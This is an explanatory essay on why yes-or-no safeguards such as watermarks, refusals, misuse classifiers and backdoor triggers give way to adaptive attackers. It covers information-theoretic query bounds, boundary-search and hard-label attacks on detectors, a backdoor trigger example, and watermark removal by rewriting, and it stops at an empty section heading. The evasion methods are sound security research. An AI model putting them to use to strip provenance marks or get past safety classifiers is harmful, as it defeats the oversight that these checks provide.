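# Why one-bit safety signals are fragile against adaptive adversaries

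## What is a one-bit safety signal, and what does an adaptive attacker do to it?

A one-bit safety signal is a safeguard whose result has only two values. An image carries a watermark or it does not, a chatbot answers a request or refuses it, and an alarm trips or stays silent. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) use such signals to trace pictures and text back to the model that made them, and to withhold dangerous help from people who would misuse it. Most of the appeal of a two-valued result is that it is easy to act on, but it is also easy to probe. An attacker who sees the result can change the input slightly, try again, and after many attempts work out where the safeguard stops working.

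Such a person is an adaptive attacker, someone who knows that the defence exists and changes each attempt based on earlier results. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences for language models, tuning their methods to each one. Their attacks got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

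### Four kinds of signal

A watermark is a pattern hidden in a picture, a recording or a text. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's watermark for images. An encoder changes the pixels of a finished image too slightly for people to notice, and a decoder looks for the change. By 2025 Google had marked more than ten billion images and video frames this way. According to Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* page, anyone can now upload a picture to Gemini, Search or Chrome and ask whether it has the mark.

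A trigger is an input pattern that switches a model to a behaviour it otherwise does not show. In a harmless example, *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes small models trained to name capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong one. In some training examples, the phrase "Quartz ledger:" came before the question, and the models were trained to agree with the user instead. The models answer about 88% of ordinary questions correctly, but they almost always agree with the wrong suggestion when the phrase comes first. Usually an attacker plants the trigger and the defender looks for it, but the roles can be reversed, since some developers plant triggers as fingerprints to recognise their own models later.

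Refusals come either from the model itself, which its developer has trained to decline, or from a separate misuse classifier that screens the traffic. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes separate classifiers, small AI systems that screen for hazardous biology. When one fires, the request goes to Opus 5, a model with less biological ability. Anthropic explains that the classifiers check everything the model reads, including search results and files, so text the user never typed can cause a block.

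The fourth kind is the tripwire, a hidden check that should never fire in normal use, so that one firing counts as an alarm. An example is a decoy file that no employee has any reason to open. In *Fraternal Twins*, Quiring, Arp and Rieck (2017) built something close to a tripwire around a watermark detector. Honest users submit recognisable pictures, perhaps brightened or compressed, while an attacker probing the detector's limits often submits badly damaged ones, for instance with large areas turned grey. So they added a second check that measured how far each submission was from the ordinary variations of the picture. If a submission was too far, the system gave random answers, though it could also have blocked the sender.

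### From a score to a yes or no

Almost none of these systems are binary internally. The SynthID decoder computes a number, which Google compares with a threshold set after training. The tripwire of Quiring and colleagues averages the distances to the three nearest known variations and compares that average with a fixed threshold. Anthropic depicts its classifiers as a movable boundary, with a ["safety margin"](#) of probably innocent requests that it blocks anyway. It made that margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

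Even a trigger can work some of the time when only part of it is present. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) trained models to print a fixed hostile sentence whenever the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. This trigger is five tokens long (tokens are the chunks of text a model reads), and the researchers tested random selections of them. In the smallest model, a single token set off the behaviour about half the time. Damaged triggers worked much less well in another family, Phi-4-mini, and the researchers found no clear pattern by model size.

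Reducing a score to one bit loses information, and choosing the threshold is a separate decision. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) makes the point that a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, can rank dangerous cases above safe ones quite well and still make a poor alarm at the one threshold its operator has to choose.

Suppose a service receives 10,000 requests a day, of which 10 are harmful. At a low threshold, the classifier catches 9 of the 10 but also flags 1% of the innocent requests, or about 100. Those 100 are false positives, and the harmful request it misses is a false negative. When the operator raises the threshold, the false-positive rate (the share of innocent requests flagged) drops to 0.1%, or about 10 requests, but the classifier now catches only 6 harmful requests and misses 4. The operator has traded false positives for false negatives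 without improving the classifier.

The same trade-off appears in practice. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) tested security alarms and found that when one group of systems used Google's Gemini model to filter out false alarms, the share of real attacks detected fell from 53% to between 30% and 41%. A better-built system in the same work cut false alarms from 13.3 to 3.3 a day without losing any attack it had already found. A score that better separates harmful from harmless cases can reduce both errors. Anthropic says its August 2026 update did this for biology, with about 85% fewer requests diverted. It gave no figure for harmful requests missed, saying only that the new classifier still generally flags them.

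The more pictures a detector checks, the lower its false-positive rate must be. Gowal and colleagues compared watermarks at a rate of 0.1%, which would wrongly flag 10,000 of ten million unmarked pictures. Gesny and Giboulot (2026), in *Do Modern Post-Hoc Watermarking Methods Beat Broken-Arrows?*, set their threshold at one in a million, which would wrongly flag 10. Google also allows its detector a third result, which is to abstain.

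### Four quantities that "one bit" runs together

People who call a signal "one-bit" may mean any of four things, and a system can provide a lot of information in one of these senses but little in the others.

A signal's payload is the number of message bits it carries beyond its presence. A zero-bit watermark carries no message, so a detector can only show whether it is present. Some authors call it one-bit because the detector's output is yes or no. A multi-bit watermark also carries a message, such as a user number. The SynthID variant that Google offers to partners holds 136 bits, and some recent research systems hold 1,024. Writers on backdoors use "payload" to mean the behaviour that a trigger switches on.

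Feedback is what an outsider learns from each query to the detector. The amount of feedback can differ from the size of the payload. For example, a watermark with 136 message bits gives the public only one bit per query if the public tool reports just "present" or "absent". Google's *SynthID Detector* announcement describes a portal that gives more, since it can highlight which parts of a file are more likely to carry the mark.

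The secret key is the hidden information an attacker would need to predict or forge the signal. Many modern image watermarks carry hundreds of message bits but have no key, and *Optimizing and Securing the Modern Watermarking Channel for Images* (2026) concludes that they therefore have no security. A key can also be too short to protect the signal. *Confidential Error-Correcting Codes* (2026) discusses an image watermark called T2SMark whose 16-bit master key leaves an attacker 65,536 keys to try, which a computer can do easily.

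Redundancy means spreading one signal over many places, or checking it with several detectors. Gesny and Giboulot (2026), in *Secure Seed-Based Multi-bit Watermarking for Diffusion Models from First Principles*, give the price of the spreading. If editing an image flips each embedded bit with probability p, each bit can reliably carry only

C = 1 − h(p), where h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

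and a message of M bits needs at least M/C embedded bits. With 11% of bits flipped, C is about one half, so a 100-bit message takes up 200 bits. The formula treats the flips as independent accidents. An attacker chooses which bits to flip, and so redundancy that survives compression may not survive an attack.

A larger payload also leaves less room for redundancy. In the text watermarks that *Every Bit, Everywhere, All at Once* (2026) compares, a larger payload made the watermark itself harder to detect.

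### Why a password survives yes-or-no answers

A good password resists guessing even though a password check returns one bit and anyone may query it. If the password is 12 characters drawn at random from the 94 printable symbols on a keyboard, there are about 5 × 10²³ possibilities, and an attacker making a billion guesses a second would need, on average, more than seven million years to find it.

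The password is hard to guess partly because it is long and partly because the check gives the same "no" to a guess with 11 correct characters as to a guess with none. If the check instead reported how many of the leading characters were correct, an attacker could find the same 12-character password one character at a time, in at most 12 × 94 = 1,128 guesses.

Most AI safeguards cannot copy this property because they have to accept near misses. A watermark must survive cropping and compression, and a misuse classifier must recognise a dangerous request in new words. Similar inputs therefore tend to get the same answer, and an attacker can search for the boundary where the answer changes. Triggers could in principle work like passwords, but Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) calls them "fuzzy" in contrast to software backdoors because, as Bullwinkel and colleagues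 found, part of the trigger phrase is often enough to activate the backdoor.

Another difference from passwords is that an attacker may not need to know the key, in which case making it longer doesn't help. Gesny and Giboulot, in their work on seed-based watermarks, imagine a user, Eve, who wants to frame another user, Camille, by making images that carry Camille's mark. In two well-known schemes, the key scrambles Camille's message, but the scrambled pattern can be read from any of her images. Eve can copy that pattern into a new picture without unscrambling it.

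### What the attacker holds

An attacker is in the strongest position when they have the detector's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. They can then calculate which small change to an input moves the score fastest, and test as often as they like in private. Cryptographers design for a case close to this. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a system should stay secure even when everything about it except the key is public. Detectors without a key fail that test. Gesny and Giboulot compare a modern watermark with Broken-Arrows, an older one that does have a key, and regard the modern one as fully compromised as soon as its detector is public.

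An attacker without the weights may still be able to query the system. If it returns the score, the attacker can see whether each small change helps. If it returns only yes or no, most small changes leave the answer the same, so the attacker has to search along a line between an input that the detector flags and one that it does not, until the answer changes. Quiring and colleagues showed that attacking a watermark detector is the same problem as attacking any other binary classifier, so attacks and defences carry over between the two fields.

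Queries help an attacker less when the attacker must choose them all before seeing any answer, as might happen when results come back late or in one batch. The answers can still help to train an imitation of the detector, but the attacker cannot use earlier answers to choose later queries closer to the detector's boundary.

The last kind of attacker has only samples, such as a folder of Camille's images, and no access to the detector. Some of these attackers alter an image without being able to check whether the change worked. Others use a stand-in for the detector, such as a model that classifies pictures as natural-looking or not. When the attacker wants to recover the key, Gesny and Giboulot measure security by how many marked images the attacker needs to estimate it better than random guessing would.

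### What an attack costs

Almost any safeguard can be broken with unlimited effort, so the useful measure is how much effort an attack takes. This is most often counted in queries. Gesny and Giboulot allowed 2,000 yes-or-no queries per image in their black-box tests. GCG, an automatic method that searches for a string of text to break a model's refusals, uses 512 queries at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in all, for a 20-token string. Nasr and colleagues note that skilled people often do better by trial and error. The effort is then measured in hours of expert work.

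Computing time is another unit. Nasr and colleagues distinguish a defence that would take more computation to break than current technology can deliver, as good encryption does, from one that a cluster of graphics processors can break in 24 hours. They do not count the day's delay as real security.

Operators can charge for queries. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* says users can edit a blocked message and retry, but certain requests are charged even when they are blocked before any output. The stated purpose of the charge is to disrupt coordinated attacks. If the operator also bans suspicious users, attackers lose accounts as well as money.

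Finally, an attacker can always remove a watermark by ruining the picture, so researchers report how much quality is lost in a successful removal. They usually measure this by peak signal-to-noise ratio in decibels, where a higher figure means a less visible change. When an attacker evades a misuse classifier, the equivalent loss is an answer too vague or garbled to use.

These units do not convert neatly into one another. Needing ten times as many queries is a serious obstacle for an attacker who risks an account with each one, but hardly matters if the queries are free and a script sends them. Attacks also become easier once somebody publishes the method, which is why Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks (ways of prompting a model past its safeguards) scores how hard a technique is to discover separately from how hard it is to use.

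Which of the four quantities (payload, feedback, secret key or redundancy) makes one-bit signals fragile, and which is worth a defender's money to increase? The answers may differ. For example, the weakness might come from the feedback, while the cheapest fix is a longer key.

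## How much does each yes-or-no answer tell an attacker?

A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, and usually much less, because the attacker can often predict it. If p is the probability that the detector will flag a query, then the answer carries on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. This is the binary entropy, the same function that appeared as h(p) in the formula for redundancy. It equals 1 bit at p = 0.5, 0.081 bits at p = 0.01 and 0.011 bits at p = 0.001.

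A detector that nearly always gives the same answer leaks very little per query on average, even though its rare alarms are very informative. If the alarm goes off once in a thousand queries, each alarm gives the attacker log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. But the other 999 answers were almost certain anyway and give only 0.0014 bits each, so the average over all thousand is 0.011 bits.

### The fewest queries that can find a secret

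Suppose a detector holds a secret key of k random bits, and each answer depends only on the query and the key. To be sure of the key, the attacker needs every possible key to produce a different list of answers, so the whole list must carry k bits. A list of answers can't carry more than the sum of what each answer carries. If the chance of a flag never exceeds p, and p is at most one half, then n answers carry at most n × H(p) bits. It follows that

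n ≥ k / H(p).

For a 128-bit key, the attacker needs at least 128 queries if yes and no are equally likely, about 1,600 if one query in a hundred raises a flag, and about 11,000 if one in a thousand does. With a password check, p is the chance that a single guess is right, which is 2⁻¹²⁸ for a 128-bit key. The formula then gives close to 2¹²⁸ queries, about as many as trying every key.

Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, prove a more general version for attacks on language models. It covers attackers who choose each query after seeing the earlier answers, and it allows them to fail with some small probability ε. The minimum number of queries becomes

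n ≥ ((1 − ε)k − 1) / I,

where I is the number of bits about the secret that one response leaks. For a yes-or-no answer, I cannot exceed H(p). With a 1% chance of failure, the minimum for the 128-bit key drops only from 128 to 126.

Kaneko and Baldwin also give a shorter formula, log₂(1/ε)/I, which they apply even to secrets with only two possible values. It can't be right for all such secrets. If one answer fully reveals the secret, I is 1 bit and one query is enough, but the formula gives seven at a 1% error rate. The version for long secrets doesn't have this problem.

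The bound is a minimum, and it depends on p, which the attacker can influence. Someone who sends random pictures to a watermark detector will almost always get "absent" and learn next to nothing. But an attacker who has one marked picture can make queries for which "present" and "absent" are about equally likely, so each answer reveals nearly a full bit.

### Finding a boundary by halving

Suppose an attacker blends a marked picture with a plain grey rectangle. The detector finds the mark at 0% grey but not at 100%, so its answer changes at some boundary in between. The attacker first tests the 50% blend. If the detector still finds the mark, the boundary lies between 50% and 100%, and the next test is at 75%. Each answer halves the interval, so after 20 queries it is about a million (2²⁰) times smaller than at the start. If the boundary is equally likely to be anywhere, each answer gives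 the attacker a full bit of information, so no other method can guarantee the same precision with fewer queries.

Halving takes log₂(G/η) steps, rounded up, where G is the width of the starting interval and η is the precision the attacker wants. If the attacker wants relative precision, such as finding the smallest sufficient change to within 1%, each test goes at the geometric mean of the two limits. Ten queries are then enough even if the limits start a factor of 1,000 apart.

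A picture has many pixels, so the detector's boundary is a surface rather than a single point. In the simplest case, the surface is flat because the detector multiplies each of D pixel values by a secret weight, adds the results, and reports a mark if the total passes a threshold. As Quiring and colleagues explain, an attacker can start from a fixed picture and change one pixel value until the answer flips. The smaller the change needed, the larger that pixel's weight. The attacker then repeats the search for every other pixel. For D = 1,000, at 20 queries per pixel, the attack takes 20,000 queries. This is about what the bound requires, since 1,000 weights at 20 bits of precision amount to 20,000 bits.

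Now suppose the secret is only a pattern of signs, so the watermark brightens some of the 1,000 pixels and darkens the others by the same amount. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ such patterns, too many to guess, but the attacker can work out the signs one pixel at a time. The attacker first brings the picture to just below the threshold, which takes about 20 queries, and then brightens one pixel. If the detector now finds the mark, that pixel's sign is plus, and if it doesn't, the sign is minus. The attacker restores the pixel and moves on to the next. Finding the whole pattern takes a little over 1,000 queries.

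### When costs add and when they multiply

A lock with four dials of ten digits has 10,000 combinations, but if each dial clicks when it reaches the right digit, a thief needs at most 40 trials. More generally, for a secret made of k parts with N possible values each, an attacker needs at most kN trials if they can test each part separately, but up to Nᵏ if they can test only the whole secret. The 12-character password in the previous section is an example of both cases.

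The threshold lets an attacker test parts of the sign pattern separately, even though the pattern looks like a secret of the second kind because the detector gives a single verdict on the whole picture. When the total is far above the threshold, changing one pixel doesn't change the answer, but when the other 999 pixels leave the total close enough to the threshold, the last pixel decides. Unlike a password check, any detector that adds up partial evidence has such points, and a detector that tolerates cropping and compression has to add up partial evidence in some form.

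A longer key protects only against attackers who guess the key as a whole. In *Breaking the BOWS Watermarking System*, Comesaña and Pérez-González (2007) attacked a contest watermark both by guessing its key and by searching for the detector's decision boundary. Trying keys in turn took nine days of computing and succeeded because the key was a small number, 7168. The boundary search did not use the key and also removed the mark. A later contest used a 128-bit key, which ruled out guessing, but boundary search remained possible. *Fast Determination of Sensitivity in the Presence of Countermeasures in BOWS-2* (2009) describes how to get around that watermark's defences against boundary search, with each query revealing up to one bit.

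Even for guessing, the k in the bound may be smaller than the number of bits in the stored key, because a watermark detector may accept a key that is only roughly right. Bas and Furon (2012), in *Key Length Estimation of Zero-Bit Watermarking Schemes*, define the effective key length as −log₂ P, where P is the probability that a key chosen by the attacker works as well as the true one. In one well-known scheme, a random key is close enough half the time, so the effective length is one bit. In their simulations of two other schemes, the effective length fell steeply as the attacker collected more marked signals, up to 14.

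### From watermarks to spam filters

Watermarking researchers found this weakness early. In 1997 Ingemar Cox and Jean-Paul Linnartz described what became known as the sensitivity attack, in which someone with access to a detector brings a marked picture to the detector's decision boundary and then tests which small changes flip the answer. Ton Kalker then worked on estimating the hidden pattern from a detector's answers, which would let an attacker forge the mark as well as remove it.

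These early attacks relied on knowing roughly how the detector worked. The blind Newton attack, which Comesaña and Pérez-González used on the contest watermark, needs only the yes-or-no answers. It searches for the smallest change to the picture that makes the mark undetectable. For any direction of change, the attacker can locate the boundary between detected and undetected by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it. The attacker then alters the direction slightly in one pixel and measures the distance again to see whether the boundary is closer. From many such measurements, the attacker estimates the best overall direction and moves the picture that way.

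A full round on a picture of 512 by 512 pixels has 262,144 components to measure, which would take more than five million queries at 20 queries each. But the attacker can stop early. After only 4,096 components, the pictures already had a signal-to-noise ratio above 40 decibels, and another contestant, John Earl, needed slightly more than 1,500 queries because he accepted a ratio of about 35 to 38 decibels. A per-pixel count therefore overstates how many queries an attacker needs, unless the attacker wants the smallest possible change.

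Spam filter researchers arrived at the same search independently. In 2005 Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek asked how many queries a spammer needs to find a message that passes the filter with nearly the fewest possible edits. For linear filters, which have flat boundaries, their method reconstructed the boundary with one line search per feature (any property the filter measures, such as how often a word occurs).

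Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010), in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, showed that the spammer can skip the reconstruction. They considered filters in which either the flagged or the innocent messages form a convex region, meaning that a straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it. They measured how much a spammer changed a message by adding up the changes to all features.

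Suppose the flagged region is convex. All messages within a given distance of the original spam form a diamond with 2D corners, where D is the number of features, and each corner changes only one feature. If the filter flags every corner, it must also flag everything between them, so no evasion exists within that distance. If any corner gets through, the spammer has found an evasion. At most 2D queries therefore show whether the distance is large enough, and the spammer can then halve the range of distances left to search.

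With L halving steps, this takes on the order of L × D queries. Nelson and colleagues reduced the count to the order of L + √L × D by following one direction for several steps before checking the rest. At L = 20, that cuts the multiplier on D from 20 to about 4.5. They also proved that, in the worst case, any method needs at least D or L queries, whichever is larger.

The same work shows that evasion can become hard if changes are measured by straight-line distance. The diamond then becomes a ball without corners, and a spammer may need a number of queries that grows exponentially with D to be sure of a nearly minimal change. If the innocent region is the convex one, the method in that work takes on the order of D⁵ queries, or 10¹⁵ for a thousand features, which is out of reach in practice. Both results apply to attackers who want a nearly minimal change. A spammer who would accept a clumsier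 message can stop much sooner.

Nelson and colleagues also assume that the filter stays fixed and that the spammer can submit any combination of feature values. A real spammer has to write a message that has those values, and such a message may not exist.

A defender could try to make the boundary itself hard to learn. In *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, Głuch and Urbanke (2020) proved that the attacker needs more queries when the boundary has high entropy, that is, when it depends on many details the attacker doesn't know. They assumed the attacker has unlimited computing power and knows everything except the training examples and any randomness in training. For a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training example, they found a simple two-dimensional task in which the attacker needs a number of queries proportional to the number of training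 examples. They suspect that linear classifiers and neural networks are far less secure.

However, the theorem covers only attackers who want a general method that works on a large share of all inputs. It does not protect against someone who wants to clean one picture, because that person needs to know the boundary only near that picture.

### Attacks on neural networks that see only the label

An attacker can search a neural network's decision boundary locally, even though the boundary is neither flat nor convex. In a label-only attack, the attacker sees the network's final choice, such as "cat", but not its confidence. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) explains that this confines the search to a narrow zone around the boundary, where the label can change.

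An early method, the Boundary Attack of 2018, moved at random along the boundary and used a great many queries. Its successors estimated which way the boundary faced, much as the blind Newton attack does. *RayS* (Chen, 2020) reduced the number of queries by searching sign patterns instead. Every pixel value moves up or down by the same amount, and the attack flips the signs of a large block at once. If the flip brings the boundary closer, the attack keeps it, then moves on to smaller and smaller blocks. For a standard picture with about 150,000 colour values, the number of possible patterns has more than 45,000 digits, but the attack tests one block at a time, so the queries needed for each block add up rather than multiply.

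Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) improved on this in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*. Their attack starts with a pattern based on the picture's own mix of coarse and fine detail, which requires no queries, and groups neighbouring pixels that have the same sign. That leaves roughly 6,000 to 20,000 groups to search instead of 150,000 separate values.

In tests on ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, each attack was limited to 5,000 queries and to changes of up to 5% of the brightness range. The new attack succeeded on all 200 pictures, with an average of 180 queries and a median of 39. RayS also succeeded on all of them, with an average of 522 and a median of 263. Against four commercial image-labelling services, the new attack typically needed 10 to 20 queries.

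A median of 39 queries is far below the three million that would be needed at 20 per colour value, because the attacker does not need the whole pattern. Liu and colleagues cite earlier findings that getting the signs right for the most influential 20 to 30% of values is enough to fool a classifier more than 70% of the time.

The task was also easy, because ResNet-50 has 1,000 labels and any wrong one counted as a success. An attacker facing a safety classifier has to get one particular answer, "not flagged", and may have to keep the harmful content intact too. How a classifier was trained also matters. When Liu and colleagues attacked an ImageNet classifier that its developers had trained on attack examples, their method succeeded only about half the time within 1,000 queries.

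### Would a more detailed answer be safer?

Some detectors return a score, such as "87% likely to carry a watermark". Showing an attacker this score as well as the yes-or-no verdict can't make the attack harder, provided the score hasn't been falsified, because the attacker can always ignore it and use only the verdict.

In practice, seeing a score makes the attack much easier, because the score can change even when the verdict does not. Square Attack, a standard method that uses scores, changes a randomly placed square of the picture and keeps the change if the score improves. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019) reported in *Square Attack* that the method needed 1.8 to 3 times fewer queries than the best earlier one.

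Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026) write in *Random Logit Scaling* that attackers need dozens of queries if they see scores and thousands if they see only labels. Measurements by Liu and colleagues suggest that "thousands" is now too high an estimate for ordinary image classifiers.

Kaneko and Baldwin tested seven language models to measure how the amount of detail an attacker sees affects the number of queries an attack needs. The attackers tried to extract a model's hidden instructions, make it produce harmful text, or recover passages it had been trained to forget. Attackers who saw only the model's text needed about a thousand queries. They needed about a hundred when they also saw the logits, the numerical scores behind each choice of word, and a few dozen when they saw the model's written reasoning.

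| Target | What the attacker sees | Queries per success |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers, general estimate (Dashtbani and colleagues) | Scores | Dozens |
| Image classifiers, general estimate (Dashtbani and colleagues) | Label only | Thousands |
| ResNet-50, RayS attack (Liu and colleagues) | Label only | Average 522, median 263 |
| ResNet-50, newest attack (Liu and colleagues) | Label only | Average 180, median 39 |
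| Seven language models (Kaneko and Baldwin) | Text only | About 1,000 |
| Seven language models (Kaneko and Baldwin) | Text and logits | About 100 |
| Seven language models (Kaneko and Baldwin) | Text and written reasoning | A few dozen |

Kaneko and Baldwin also tested the theory's prediction that the number of queries an attack needs falls in proportion to the number of bits leaked. On all seven models, twice as many leaked bits meant about half as many queries for attacks that adapted to each response. The relation nearly vanished for attacks that merely reworded the same request until something worked, because they didn't use the leaked information to choose the next query.

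Attackers can also get information from sources other than the target. *BlackboxBench* (2023), which compared 29 query-based attacks on the same image classifiers, found that attacks had become steadily more efficient, both when they used the target's scores and when they used only its labels. The best attacks in both groups used a substitute model, the attacker's own network that behaves somewhat like the target. Attackers can learn from the substitute without querying the target, so hiding the target's scores does not take that information away.

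A defender who wants to publish scores can falsify them. Dashtbani and colleagues multiply the classifier's internal scores by a random factor for each query, which preserves the order of the labels and therefore the verdict. This greatly reduced the success of score-based attacks. But they point out that it has no effect on label-only attacks, because the label is still correct.

Falsifying scores without randomness worked less well. An earlier defence bent the scores into a fixed wave so that attackers would get stuck in its dips. Dashtbani and colleagues defeated it with an attack that reverses direction whenever it stops making progress, which raised the attack success rate by more than 35%. At best, then, false scores force an attacker back to the label-only search, which the defender could also achieve by publishing no scores.

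Withholding scores is still worthwhile. In the language-model tests, attacks were about ten times as expensive without the logits. That usefully delays attackers where queries are expensive, but it protects far less than a long password does.

Non-numeric detail can also help an attacker. The highlighting in Google's SynthID Detector portal could show an attacker which areas of a file still need work. The attacker could then treat those areas one at a time, so the effort of removing the mark would add across areas instead of multiplying.

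## How do present-or-absent watermarks fail?

A language model writes by choosing one token after another, and several candidates are often about equally good. Text watermarks use that freedom. In the scheme that John Kirchenbauer and colleagues introduced in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023), a secret rule splits the vocabulary into favoured and unfavoured words, and the model leans slightly towards the favoured ones. Readers don't notice this, but someone who knows the rule can detect the watermark by counting the favoured words.

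### Counting favoured words

Suppose the rule favours half of the vocabulary. A person who doesn't know the rule will use about T/2 favoured words in a text of T words, with a standard deviation of √(T/4). If the detector counts G favoured words, it computes

z = (G − T/2) / √(T/4),

which is the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds chance.

In a text of 200 words, chance alone gives about 100 favoured words, with a standard deviation of 7.1. If the model used 140, the count is 5.7 standard deviations above that average (z = 5.7). With a threshold of z = 4, the detector flags any 200-word text with at least 129 favoured words. If each word is an independent coin toss, it wrongly flags about one unmarked text in 30,000.

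If an attacker who doesn't know the rule replaces 60 of the 200 words, or 30%, on average 42 of the words removed were favoured and 30 of the replacements are favoured by chance. The count of favoured words drops from 140 to 128, and z drops to 3.96, just below the threshold. Since 128 is an average, only about half of such rewrites escape detection. An attacker who can query the detector can keep replacing words until the result changes. Without that access, the attacker would have to replace about 55% of the words to escape 19 times in 20.

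An attacker who knew the rule would need to replace only 12 favoured words with unfavoured ones, so secrecy makes the attacker do about five times as much work in this example. Longer texts also help the defender. At the same 70% share of favoured words, a 1,000-word text has a z of 12.6, and an attacker who doesn't know the rule has to rewrite about 68% of it. A 50-word text has a z of only 2.8, so the detector misses it even if nobody has edited it.

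*Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) describes a simpler variant of the original scheme, in which the secret key is one fixed list of favoured words. Anyone who collects enough marked text could work out which words the model overuses. The original scheme avoids this by changing the list according to the preceding words, but then replacing a word also changes the list for what follows. If the list depends on one preceding word, 30 well-spaced replacements damage the watermark as much as 60 would with a fixed list.

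Claude's watermark works slightly differently. According to Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), the key and the last few words determine which suitable candidate the model picks, so no word is favoured overall. The limits are similar, with detection working poorly on short passages and code and factual text leaving few free choices that could carry a mark. Anthropic expects the watermark to remain detectable after light editing but accepts that a complete rewrite removes it.

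### When nothing is left to detect

Francati, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models*, prove a general limit of this kind. In their model, a watermark is a sequence of symbols from an alphabet of size q, and the detector holds a secret key. They ask two things of the detector. It should almost never accept a sequence that someone chose without the key, and it should still recognise the marked sequence after an attacker has altered it. They prove that no scheme can do both once the attacker may randomly corrupt more than a fraction

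1 − 1/q

of the symbols. For a binary watermark the limit is one half, and for an alphabet of four symbols it is three quarters.

To prove this, suppose the attacker replaces every symbol with a random one. Each replacement matches the original with probability 1/q, so on average a fraction 1 − 1/q of the symbols change. The result is a completely random sequence unrelated to the key. The detector must both reject it as unmarked and recognise it as an altered watermark, which is a contradiction.

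Even if the first requirement is relaxed to allow wrongly accepting half of all random sequences, the detector still misses about half of the altered watermarks. Redundancy can't change the limit, because the capacity C = 1 − h(p) is zero at p = ½. Below the limit, a simple scheme works in which the key itself is the marked sequence and the detector accepts any sequence close enough to it.

The theorem rules out only watermarks that survive the complete loss of their signal, because flipping each bit with probability one half is the same as replacing every bit with a coin toss. Flipping every bit wouldn't work for the attacker, since a perfectly reversed pattern is as unlikely by chance as a perfect match. The detector in *LiBRA* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests for both, so an attacker has to finish with close to half of the bits matching.

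It is more worrying that a picture may have to change only a little before it reaches the limit. Francati and colleagues tested an image watermark published by Sam Gunn, Xuandong Zhao and Dawn Song. The image generator starts with 16,384 random numbers and gradually turns them into a picture. The watermark sets whether each number is positive or negative. The detector works backwards from the picture to estimate the original numbers, compares the signs, and corrects errors. About 10% of the signs come out wrong even when nobody has edited the picture.

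Most edits did limited damage. Noise, blur and colour adjustments caused at most 26% errors. Heavy JPEG compression visibly degraded the picture but caused only 32%, which the decoder reduced to 10%. However, when the researchers cropped off a narrow border and enlarged the rest to the original size, about half of the signs flipped (48% in the example they analyse). They repeated this on more than a thousand pictures, which looked almost the same afterwards, and the decoder failed every time.

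Still, crop-and-resize probably misaligned the watermark more than it destroyed it. When Francati and colleagues cropped a picture and filled the border with black instead of enlarging the rest, only about 17% of the signs flipped. This suggests a detector could try undoing various crops and enlargements before reading the signs. But each alignment it tries adds another chance of a false positive, so it would need a stricter threshold. Crop-and-resize defeats the published detector, but a different detector for the same watermark might still work.

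### Removing a mark without querying the detector

In *Watermarks in the Sand*, Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) prove that strong watermarks are impossible under two assumptions. They call a watermark strong if no attacker with realistic computing power can remove it without clearly lowering the quality of the output. Their attacker doesn't need the key, the detector's answers, or knowledge of which scheme the model uses.

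The attack depends on two assumptions. The first is that the attacker can judge whether a changed output answers the original prompt as well as before. The second is that the attacker can make small random changes that have a reasonable chance of preserving quality. Over many steps, these changes must also lead to a wide range of other good answers. The attacker makes one change at a time and keeps it only if quality doesn't drop.

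After enough steps, the text is a good answer with almost no connection to the model's original answer. A detector with a low false-positive rate flags very few such answers, so the watermark is almost certainly gone. Using a longer key or hiding the detector doesn't prevent this.

Zhang and colleagues tried this on three text watermarks in Llama 2 outputs. A small language model proposed replacements for short passages, and GPT-3.5 or a scoring model rejected the bad ones.

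| Watermark | Average z before | Average z after | GPT-4's preference, from −1 (original) to +1 (altered) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirchenbauer's changing lists | 6.2 | 1.6 | −0.09 |
| Fixed list | 8.2 | 1.5 | −0.08 |
| A scheme that changes only the source of randomness | 3.5 | 0.7 | −0.07 |

GPT-4 rated the altered texts only slightly worse. But those ratings cover only successful attacks, so they don't measure how often the method failed or needed many more steps.

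The second assumption, that small steps connect all the good answers to each other, is harder to check than the first. Zhang and colleagues reasonably argue that a watermark needs a prompt with many good answers, since a prompt with only one correct answer leaves no room for a mark. But small steps may not connect all of those answers. The connection seems likely for a school essay, where any essay that would earn the same grade will do. It is less clear for a forger who needs a particular face in a particular place, because most alternative pictures would be useless.

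Francati and colleagues point out that the argument gives no threshold at which the mark disappears. A watermark could be removable in principle but still take more steps to remove than most people would bother with. Zhang and colleagues accept that weaker watermarks have uses, such as keeping AI text out of training data or making cheating less convenient, but expect a determined attacker to get past them.

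Anthropic says it is "arguable" whether a completely rewritten text still counts as AI-generated. That is reasonable when a person rewrites every sentence by hand, but it is a weak answer to Zhang and colleagues, whose attacker uses a second model to do the rewriting, so the finished text is still machine-written. Their first assumption, that the attacker can judge the quality of a text, has become easier to satisfy since 2023 because cheap models now do this well.

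### The BOWS contests

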